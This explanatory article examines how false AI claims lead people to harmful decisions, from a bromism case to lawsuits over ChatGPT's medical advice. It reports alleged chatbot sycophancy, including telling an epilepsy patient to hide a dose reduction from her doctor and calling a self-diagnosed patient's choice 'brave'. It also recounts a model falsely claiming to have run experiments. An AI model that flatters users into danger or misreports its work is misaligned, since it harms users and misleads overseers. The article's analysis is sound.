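# Decisions built on false premises: how confidently wrong AI claims lead to harmful actions

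## How a false claim becomes a harmful act

Conversational AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. These systems answer questions on almost any subject in fluent, confident prose, and some of what they state is untrue. Many of these errors do no damage, but some become false premises. A false premise is a factual claim that is untrue, or untrue in the situation at hand, and from which somebody reasons to a decision. A person who starts from one can reason with great care and still do something harmful.

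### The man who gave up chloride

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a case from Seattle in which a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. He tried to escape, and the hospital put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3. The resulting illness is called bromism. He spent three weeks in hospital, where he received fluids and an antipsychotic drug, and he was still well two weeks after he left. The stay was in 2024, according to an editor's note on *Incident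 1166* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people have linked to AI.

Once he had improved, the man explained what he had been eating. He had read about the ill effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised that the literature dealt only with reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months.

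The blood level and the illness are established facts, but the content of the conversation is not. The doctors had no log of it and could only infer from the dates that the man had used version 3.5 or 4.0 of ChatGPT. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test is limited because the question did not mention food. A later retelling, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, describes the doctors as asking how to remove chloride from the diet, which would have been a far more damning test than the one they ran.

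Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that journalists at 404 Media repeated the experiment, asking the same question without any context. The suggestions included sodium bromide, and the reply asked for more context but again gave no warning. In October 2026 Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots and reported that none of them made the bromide mistake, though he criticized what their answers left out. None of these tests can show what the man saw on his screen.

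One ambiguous clause in the case report makes it hard to tell who made the mistake. Eichenberger and colleagues write that the man had read that chloride can be swapped with bromide, "though likely for other purposes ...". Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* (2025) treats the quoted words as the doctors' own comment, in which case ChatGPT may not have mentioned those purposes at all. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) treats them as something the man had read and disregarded, which would make the mistake his.

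It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed. Packer, a psychiatrist, argues in Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) that the Seattle patient may have had paranoid tendencies before he took any bromide, since he distilled his own water. Packer also recalls an earlier patient who got bromism, with no AI involved, from six or seven bottles a day of Bromo-Seltzer, a stomach remedy. The Seattle patient had already decided to give up chloride, and if his account is right, ChatGPT suggested only the substitute.

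### A true sentence can supply a false premise

Outside the body, bromide can often replace chloride. Jacob Glanville, a biotechnology executive, told Fox News that lists of chemical reactions often give sodium bromide as a replacement for sodium chloride, The Jerusalem Post reported. Sodium bromide is also used to treat water in swimming pools, hot tubs and industrial cooling systems, according to the label in the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Bromide Plus* (2024). EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Inorganic Halides* (1993) explains that chlorine or a similar activator converts the bromide to hypobromous acid, which kills algae and bacteria.

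In food, bromide is a harmful substitute for chloride because the two are so alike. Bromide ions are nearly the same size as chloride ions and have the same charge, so they pass through the chloride channels of nerve cells and disturb the brain's electrical activity. According to the EPA fact sheet, one or two grams of bromide salts a day are enough to depress the nervous system. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) set a tolerable daily intake of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority. For a 70-kilogram person, that limit is 28 milligrams of bromide a day, and one gram of sodium bromide contains almost 800 milligrams.

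Adding the words "in food" does not fully settle the question either. In 1871 a short medical note, *Bromide of Sodium*, passed on the advice of a New York doctor, Meredith Clymer, that sodium bromide tastes very like common salt and can replace it on bread, butter and eggs. Clymer was treating epilepsy and wanted the bromide to affect the nervous system, usually giving 20 grains three times a day, or about four grams a day. The Seattle patient made the same swap only to get a healthier seasoning.

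Whether "bromide can replace chloride" is true depends on the purpose, which a short answer can leave out. The philosopher H. P. Grice studied how a speaker can mean something that the spoken sentence does not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she tells him she isn't by replying that she has to work. Similarly, a reader who asks how to get chloride out of his diet will take "bromide" to mean "bromide, in your diet". The sentence may be correct chemistry, and someone who graded it by itself would mark it right, even though the claim the reader takes from it is false. Eichenberger and colleagues call this "decontextualized information" and think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute.

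### The chain from claim to act

The path from the answer to the hospital bed has six steps.

1. The system presents a claim as fact: bromide can replace chloride.
2. The person accepts the claim and does not look it up elsewhere.
3. He infers something from it, here that sodium bromide can replace table salt.
4. He decides what to do, which was to try it on himself.
5. He acts. He orders the salt and eats it every day.
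6. He learns of the error late, or never.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or editing files. It can generate a false claim and act on it before a person has read it.

The last step determines how long the harm goes on. Bromide leaves the human body slowly. Bennekou and colleagues put its half-life at about 285 hours, or 12 days. At that rate, someone who takes the same amount every day ends up carrying roughly 17 days' worth. Most of the build-up happens over the first several weeks, so the first meal gives no warning. When the man fell ill, his symptoms included paranoia, and he suspected his neighbour.

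### Why checking the reasoning does not help

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument therefore guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true.

Suppose the man's premise was "bromide can safely replace chloride in anything I eat". It follows that he can safely put sodium bromide on his dinner. Rechecking that inference won't reveal an error, because the error is in the premise. If his premise was instead the true claim "bromide can replace chloride for some purposes", the conclusion doesn't follow. A careful reader could catch the gap, but only if the words "for some purposes" are still there, because without them the argument looks like the valid one.

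The textbook *Philosophy 112* says "there is no general logical theory" for assessing whether a given premise is true. That takes verification, which means checking a claim against a source other than the system that made it. Neither asking a chatbot to review its argument nor thinking harder about what it wrote counts as verification.

The man's doctors faced a false premise too, and they caught it the same way. The hospital's standard chloride test also responds to bromide, so it gave a falsely high chloride level of 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal ceiling of 108. But doctors routinely subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium to get a figure called the anion gap, which is normally positive. His was 141 minus 126 minus 36, or minus 21, so the chloride reading did not fit the other measurements. The doctors consulted poison control specialists, ruled out aspirin-type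 drugs and high blood fats as the cause, and settled on bromide as the most likely explanation. A different kind of test, mass spectrometry, measured the bromide level. The man had no comparable test for the claim he relied on, though a search for the toxicity of sodium bromide might have served as one.

A false premise does not always lead to a bad outcome. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Evaluating Arguments* gives an example of a valid argument with two false premises and a true conclusion: all women are Romans, and Caesar was a woman, so Caesar was a Roman. Similarly, a person can get a false answer about a medicine and still take the right dose, by luck or because the error did not affect the decision. This is one reason the number of false answers is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

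### Counting the harm

A language model hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model generates and presents as fact. This meaning is unrelated to the hallucinations the Seattle patient had. If the answer he read was only that bromide can replace chloride, it was not a hallucination in this sense, although it gave him a false premise.

Confidence is how sure a source is, or sounds. A model can express it through an assured tone or a stated percentage, and researchers can also measure the probability the model assigns to its answer internally. These measures can disagree. Calibration is how closely a source's confidence matches how often its claims are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "90% sure" a hundred times, about ninety of those forecasts come true. A well-calibrated source can still be wrong often, as long as it expresses low confidence in claims that are likely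 to be wrong.

Reliance means letting an AI system's answer affect a decision, and overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. The two feel the same to the person deciding. The medical review *Artificial intelligence in medicine* therefore asks doctors to learn "when to rely on what [AI] says" and when to be sceptical.

With these terms in hand, a simple model gives the number of harmful acts as a product:

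harmful acts = answers × share false × share of those accepted × share of those acted on × share of those acts that do harm

The numbers in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the product behaves.

| | Starting point | Half the errors, same acceptance | Half the errors, higher acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| False | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) | 10,000 (1%) |
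| Accepted | 16,000 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) | 9,500 (95%) |
| Acted on | 1,600 (10%) | 800 (10%) | 950 (10%) |
| Harmful acts | 80 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 47.5 (5%) |

If the factors were independent, halving any one of them would halve the harm. The last column shows what happens when they are linked. People who meet fewer errors may stop looking for them, and if acceptance rises from 80% to 95% as the errors halve, the harm falls to 47.5 instead of 40. That is still a large improvement, and with these figures it always would be, because acceptance cannot go above 100%. Acceptance could rise further in a more sceptical public. If people began by accepting 40% of false answers and came to accept 80%, halving the errors would not reduce the harm at all. Growth in use can also increase the total. Two million answers at the lower error rate and 95% acceptance would lead to 95 harmful acts, more than at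 the start, although each answer would be less likely to cause harm. Experiments are needed to find out how much acceptance changes with accuracy.

The product also leaves out whatever good the 980,000 true answers did. It might miss a case like the bromide one too, because the sentence could pass as true and not be counted as false.

The main views differ over which factor to address. Some people want to reduce false answers by building models that decline to answer, or say they do not know, when they lack the knowledge. Others focus on the person who accepts the claim. Glanville wants users to apply their own common sense, and OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted by Live Science, tell users not to treat its output as "a sole source of truth". Another group would hold the company that supplies the system responsible for the harm, arguing that it controls the model and its warnings and can act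 on several factors at once. Some would not target any particular factor, because they expect true answers to prevent more harm than false ones cause.

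## Recorded cases of people acting on false AI claims

The best-known cases concern health, and the most detailed accounts come from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. Complaints can quote chat logs at length, while the doctors in the bromide case never had the logs. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and no court has yet tested the complaints described below.

### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medicine

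Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy from the age of 14. A drug controlled it for more than a decade, but then it stopped working and her seizures returned, sometimes more than once a day. She went on disability leave in 2021 and rarely left her flat. She started using ChatGPT in 2023, and by 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Indian Express reprinted as *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy* and The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

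In November 2025 Amazon told Wan that it was eliminating her job. She was taking lamotrigine, which controlled her seizures, but she felt that it slowed her thinking and made her speech stilted, and she worried about job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose of 400 milligrams a day. ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). Her parents allege that ChatGPT then produced a plan to reduce the dose to zero in about 25 days, which no doctor approved.

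As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, missing time and trouble remembering how she had got to bed. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's responses attributed these symptoms to her brain adjusting. Continuing the taper would have made sense if that had been true, because the symptoms would have passed, but if they were seizures, she had reason to call her doctor. The Times counted at least 158 occasions on which she expressed concern about the taper.

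In early February she went silent for about two minutes during a phone call with her father in China. The next day she described this to ChatGPT, wondered whether to slow the taper, and added, "Maybe it's not a major issue?" ChatGPT replied that she did not need to worry too much about her health. (She wrote in Chinese, and the English wording is a translation.) On 9 February she reported a seizure and difficulty speaking, and her parents allege that ChatGPT still encouraged her to continue. In her last recorded message, on 11 February, she described pain in her head, which ChatGPT allegedly called "not dangerous".

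According to the complaint, the medical examiner estimated that she died on about 12 February. The examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower end of the therapeutic range.

A doctor's appointment on 29 January and a blood test to measure her lamotrigine might have exposed the plan while she was alive. Her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the reduction at the appointment and praised her refusal of the blood test as "a very robust avoidance strategy". If they are right, ChatGPT gave her a false premise and also steered her away from the people who could have corrected it. Her father learned about the reduction and pleaded with her to listen to her doctor, but she answered that doctors didn't care how the side effects affected her.

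The chat logs make the exchange unusually well documented, and the drug level is strong evidence that she had cut her dose. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told the Times that taking her off a drug that controlled her seizures would have been inappropriate. The link to her death is less clear, because SUDEP can also kill people who take their medicine. IBTimes UK notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

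It is also hard to say what she would have done without ChatGPT. Her father knew that she had sometimes changed her medicines because she disliked the side effects. She seems to have wanted a lower dose before she had a plan for one, and the chatbot may have given her a method and a great deal of reassurance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong. Business Standard (2026) reports that 11 models in a study published in *Science* in March 2026 endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did. The newspaper adds that such research does not prove that sycophancy caused Wan's death.

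Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. One of their arguments concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI could have prohibited prescription advice just as strictly, and that doing so would have saved their daughter.

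OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking". He said ChatGPT should not replace professional care and that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent help. Wan had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. In late October, OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and the case was joining a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o. The allegations remain unproven, as The National Law Review also notes.

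### Scott Winters's five weeks in a recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, is suing over the same model. In 2024, after two years of seeing doctors who he says largely dismissed his symptoms, he was diagnosed with a bacterial overgrowth in the gut and chronic prostatitis. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring, he alleges, ChatGPT had almost entirely stopped giving such advice and was giving him dosing schedules for supplements.

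On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later a worse one forced him to abandon a sermon. Church staff called emergency medical workers, who examined him and said he appeared stable. He then described the episode to ChatGPT. Over the following days its responses gave him a diagnosis of dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that regulate heart rate, blood pressure and other functions, and explained his dizziness as his nervous system recalibrating.

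If he had that illness, resting at home was a reasonable treatment, and Winters spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. One response put his care at "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his chair, and it replied with instructions for scooting back.

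When he wrote that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, the AI's response called his choice "incredibly brave" and "physiologically sound". A later response, according to the complaint, implied that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before his emergency, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and the AI replied that it was "not something dangerous".

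On the morning of 13 July he had severe chest pain and could hardly breathe. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism: blood clots had blocked arteries in his lungs. He survived, but for several weeks he needed his family's help to stand, walk and eat. The mistaken diagnosis came to light in hospital, when he explained where he had got his medical answers. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." Another note said only that the condition was a "less likely" diagnosis.

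The complaint contains two explanations of how the advice hurt him. In one, the clots formed because he sat still for weeks, as his doctors concluded. In the other, smaller clots were already reaching his lungs and may have caused the dizziness that ChatGPT attributed to dysautonomia. Winters says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, which would mean they began before his time in the recliner. Both explanations could be true. If immobility caused the clots, the harm came from following the advice, but if he already had them, it came from going without treatment.

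His dizziness complicates the first explanation. The complaint describes him as too faint to move around the house, so he would probably have spent much of June in a chair even without ChatGPT's advice. The second explanation depends on whether he would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and whether the doctor would have found the clots. The people who examined him on 8 June didn't find them, but he had symptoms for five more weeks after that, and his wife is a registered nurse.

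Some news coverage has overstated the medical evidence. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Preyed on Pastor's Faith' and Left Him Hours From Death* reports that a doctor directly attributed the blockage to the lack of movement "recommended by the AI". In the complaint, the doctors attribute the blockage to lack of movement, but the claim that ChatGPT caused the lack of movement comes from Winters's lawyers.

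Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026, on the 21st according to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* and on the 22nd according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He accuses the company of negligence, selling a defective product, invading his privacy and unfair business practices, including practising medicine without a licence. Besides damages, he wants the court to order automatic emergency-care prompts and suspend ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's newer service for medical questions, until independent auditors certify that it is safe. ChatGPT displayed a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information, but he argues that this was inadequate.

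OpenAI disputes the broader allegations, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He also said that blaming chatbots for such mishaps risks keeping people from "powerful new tools". Business Standard, writing after the Wan lawsuit, treated liability in both cases as unresolved.

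### Samuel Nelson's overdose

Samuel Nelson, a college student, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that on the day he died ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. They also allege that it suggested he could add Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness.

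In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers also allege that ChatGPT had encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for several months before his death. The death is not in doubt, but whether he took the drugs because of the chatbot's advice is for the court to assess.

### A sore throat and a garden plant

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old father from Killarney in Ireland, had a sore throat and then trouble swallowing. He told newspapers in 2025 that he had asked ChatGPT about cancer and that its responses made it sound unlikely. He waited to see a doctor, which made sense if cancer was unlikely. Doctors later found advanced cancer of the oesophagus. He believes the reassurance delayed his diagnosis. The account is largely his own, and it cannot show whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed his prospects.

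In another case, a second person caught the error before anyone was harmed. In January 2026, a YouTuber known as Kristi told her followers that a friend had sent ChatGPT a photograph of a plant in her garden. ChatGPT identified it as carrot foliage and gave the friend more reassurance when she asked about poison hemlock. Kristi checked the photograph with a different image tool and said the plant was poison hemlock, which can kill a person who eats it. This case also rests on one person's account, and near misses like it usually go unrecorded because nobody is hurt.

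### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which brings the council and emergency services together to plan for large events, about a coming match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group decided to bar Maccabi's supporters. The police had based their advice partly on trouble at earlier matches, but their intelligence included a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

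Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, at first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee to correct himself, saying that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired days later.

The invented match may have made little difference to the ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the police's advice and found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban instead of following the evidence. He also found other errors, including an inflated figure for the number of Dutch officers deployed when Maccabi played in Amsterdam. The official record shows that a false claim from an AI system entered advice on a public decision and that the force failed to catch it, but it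 does not show that supporters would have been allowed in without Copilot's mistake.

### Three kinds of error

The table shows the reasoning in each case and how good the evidence is. The middle column gives the inference that would have been reasonable if the claim had been true.

| Case | False premise | Reasonable inference | Evidence of the exchange | Evidence that it led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
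| Wan | Her symptoms were her brain adjusting | Keep cutting the dose | Chat logs, which journalists reviewed | Low drug level; cause of death does not settle it |
| Winters | He had dysautonomia | Rest at home | Messages quoted in his complaint | Doctors' notes, as his lawyers report them |
| Nelson | The drugs were safe to combine | Take them together | Messages quoted in his parents' complaint | Alleged |
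| Tierney | Cancer was unlikely | Wait | His account to newspapers | His own belief |
| Garden plant | It was a carrot | It is safe to handle or eat | A friend's account | No harm |
| West Midlands | Maccabi had played West Ham | Count that match as evidence of risk | Chief constable's letter to MPs | Other evidence also shaped the ban |

Some of these claims were false no matter how anyone planned to use them. The match did not happen, and the plant was not a carrot. Errors of this kind are the easiest to catch, because someone can check a fixture list or ask a botanist.

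Wan's tapering plan had a flaw similar to the one in the bromide case, where a true fact was missing its condition. Doctors take patients off lamotrigine gradually, and ChatGPT's first response allegedly included the condition that a doctor should supervise, but the plan that followed left it out. If she had looked up whether people can taper off the drug, she would have found that they can. To see the problem, she would have had to notice that a doctor's guidance is needed, which the NHS includes in its advice on stopping lamotrigine.

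False reassurance is different because it leads people to do nothing. Tierney waited, Winters stayed in his chair, and Wan did not call her doctor about her symptoms. Winters could not have learned from a reference book whether his own dizziness was harmless. He needed an examination, and the reassurance made it seem unnecessary. Friends and relatives may also find it harder to intervene when someone is resting at home than when he is about to swallow something.

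A reassuring answer can also be right for most of the people who receive it. Suppose that one in a hundred people with a certain symptom has a dangerous illness. Telling each of them "this is probably harmless" is accurate, because the odds are 99 to 1. But if all hundred stay at home because of that answer, the one who is dangerously ill goes untreated. The false premise is that "probably harmless" means "no need to see a doctor".

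### What cases cannot show

These cases show that false AI claims can lead to harmful acts, and some of the ways this happens, but not how often. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, IBTimes UK reports. If one in a million of them came to serious harm from an answer, that would be 300 people a week. The few recorded cases are consistent with that rate, but also with one a hundred times lower, because nobody knows what share of cases becomes public.

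The cases that become public are not typical. Newspapers prefer deaths and narrow escapes, and lawyers need an injury serious enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit. The same two organizations, Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought both the Winters and the Nelson lawsuits, so these are not independent samples. Public records will probably never include a person who wastes a month on a useless supplement, or most people whom a chatbot correctly told to go to hospital.

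False reassurance is probably under-counted, even when the harm is serious. If someone with chest pain stays at home because a chatbot reassured them, and then dies, the family may never open the chat log. Wan's conversations became public because her parents went to court and reporters read hundreds of thousands of messages.

Cases also rarely show what the person would otherwise have done. After years of frustration with doctors, Winters had turned to the internet for answers before he used ChatGPT, and he might have found a wrong diagnosis there too. Wan might have cut her dose without a schedule, either more slowly or more abruptly than she did. To separate the effect of an answer from the effect of the person's own intentions, researchers need to compare people who got the answer with similar people who had the same problem but did not get it.

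## The view that models should not assert what they do not know

One view is that developers should prevent harm at the first step, when a system presents something untrue as fact, by building models that abstain. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Pointing out that a question assumes something untrue has the same effect, and some tests count it as abstention.

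Much of this view's appeal is that changing a model reaches all its users at once. OpenAI says 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and a warning or a lesson in scepticism has to work on each of them separately. Preventing a false claim also spares people the decisions that would follow from it. If Scott Winters's complaint is accurate, he reasoned sensibly from a diagnosis he should never have received. If he had been told that nobody could tell from a chat whether his dizziness was dangerous, he would have had no diagnosis to act on.

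The model may also hold evidence of its own uncertainty that the user cannot see. In the preprint *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited a small language model that runs on Apple devices and that outside developers can build into their apps. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using 15 features that a reader could see, such as length, hedging and the stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier ranked the right one higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

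When they instead had the model answer the same question five times and measured how much the answers agreed, the equivalent figure for trivia questions was 75%. Disagreement among the answers is a sign of uncertainty that someone who reads only one answer never sees. Comparing the answers doesn't verify them, though, because they all come from one system. Users could ask five times themselves, but software can do it for everyone.

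Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests of the model before its release, contains a more direct example. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It had no means of running code, yet it wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English descriptions, and the descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The tool's descriptions may be wrong. The example also can't show how often this happens, because it came from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged. But it does suggest that a false claim can leave a trace in the model's internal activity that is absent from the text.

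### Why true training text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known theoretical account of what causes confident false claims. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

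Mistakes in the training text could explain some of a model's false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that errors would arise even if every sentence in that text were true. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to text so that they match the text it was trained on. A program that always output "I don't know", or only repeated sentences it had stored, would make no errors. But it would be a poor model of language, because it would give no probability to true sentences it hadn't seen. A better model has to give some probability to new sentences, and it cannot always distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

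The proof compares generating statements with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Suppose half the statements in a test are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

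rate of errors generated ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. The first is accepting a false statement, which means the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will sometimes generate it. The second is rejecting a true statement, which means the model gives it too little probability and too much to other statements. If the model is calibrated, the excess can't go to the statements it accepts. Little of it can go to the true statements it rejects, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/E. The rest goes to false statements.

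Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-trained base model (one that has only been pretrained) will generate errors wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

Birthdays show how this happens. No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so if the training text never mentions the date, a calibrated model gives every date a probability of about 1 in 365. Whichever date it generates will almost certainly be wrong. The probabilities are reasonable, but the reader sees only "15 June" and cannot tell how low its probability is.

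Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many others are missing. Suppose someone reads a large pile of notices, and 20% of the birthdays in them belong to people who appear only once. Then roughly 20% of the birthdays in the next batch will belong to people who haven't appeared before. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate, devised by Alan Turing, to argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

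The exact theorem subtracts correction terms. For birthdays, with a perfectly calibrated model and a billion training examples, they lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 19%. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%, although the actual error rate could be higher.

This theory covers only some of the false claims that people act on. It predicts errors like the one West Midlands Police made in citing a match that never took place, since a model cannot work out from a general rule which clubs have met. It does not cover errors about whether bromide is poisonous, because that fact is neither rare nor arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that come from weak models. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the same company's R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Real training text also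 contains mistakes, which models can repeat.

### Why models learn to guess

Base models must make errors, but the products people use have been trained further. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a calculator and a database of answers, and output "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They argue that finished models still guess because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing.

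Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, guessing can't lower the score and may raise it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

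Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know 70 of the answers. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets six right. The guesser scores 76 and the abstaining model 70, so a developer choosing between them by score would release the guesser, even though it made 24 false statements and the abstaining model made none.

Further training can also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses.

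### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in their instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

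If a model is 60% confident in an answer and the test's threshold is 0.75, it should abstain. The penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, so the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under ordinary grading, the expected score for the same guess is +0.6. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which doesn't match its own formula. With that penalty, the expected score for answering would be −0.2, so the model should still abstain.)

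| Threshold | Points lost for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

In the earlier example of two models, a threshold of 0.75 would leave the honest model's score at 70 points and cut the guesser's from 76 to 4.

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The proposal is unusual because the instructions state the threshold, which lets one model adjust to each threshold. Without that information, a cautious model does well under a harsh penalty and a bold one does well under a mild penalty, so no model is best overall unless it is always right.

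Kalai and colleagues want to apply the rule to the mainstream tests. Researchers have already built special tests for hallucination, but a developer that improves its score on one of those may lose points on all the others. Changing the mainstream tests requires the people who run tests and leaderboards to cooperate, because a single company that taught its model to abstain would rank lower under the existing scoring. Kalai and colleagues' case for the rule is theoretical. They show what a model should do to maximize its score, but they did not train a model on the rule to see whether its errors fell.

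### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written rules are closer to the proposed scoring than to the scoring the tests use. The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the outcomes when a model is unsure from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Ordinary grading gives the last three the same score.

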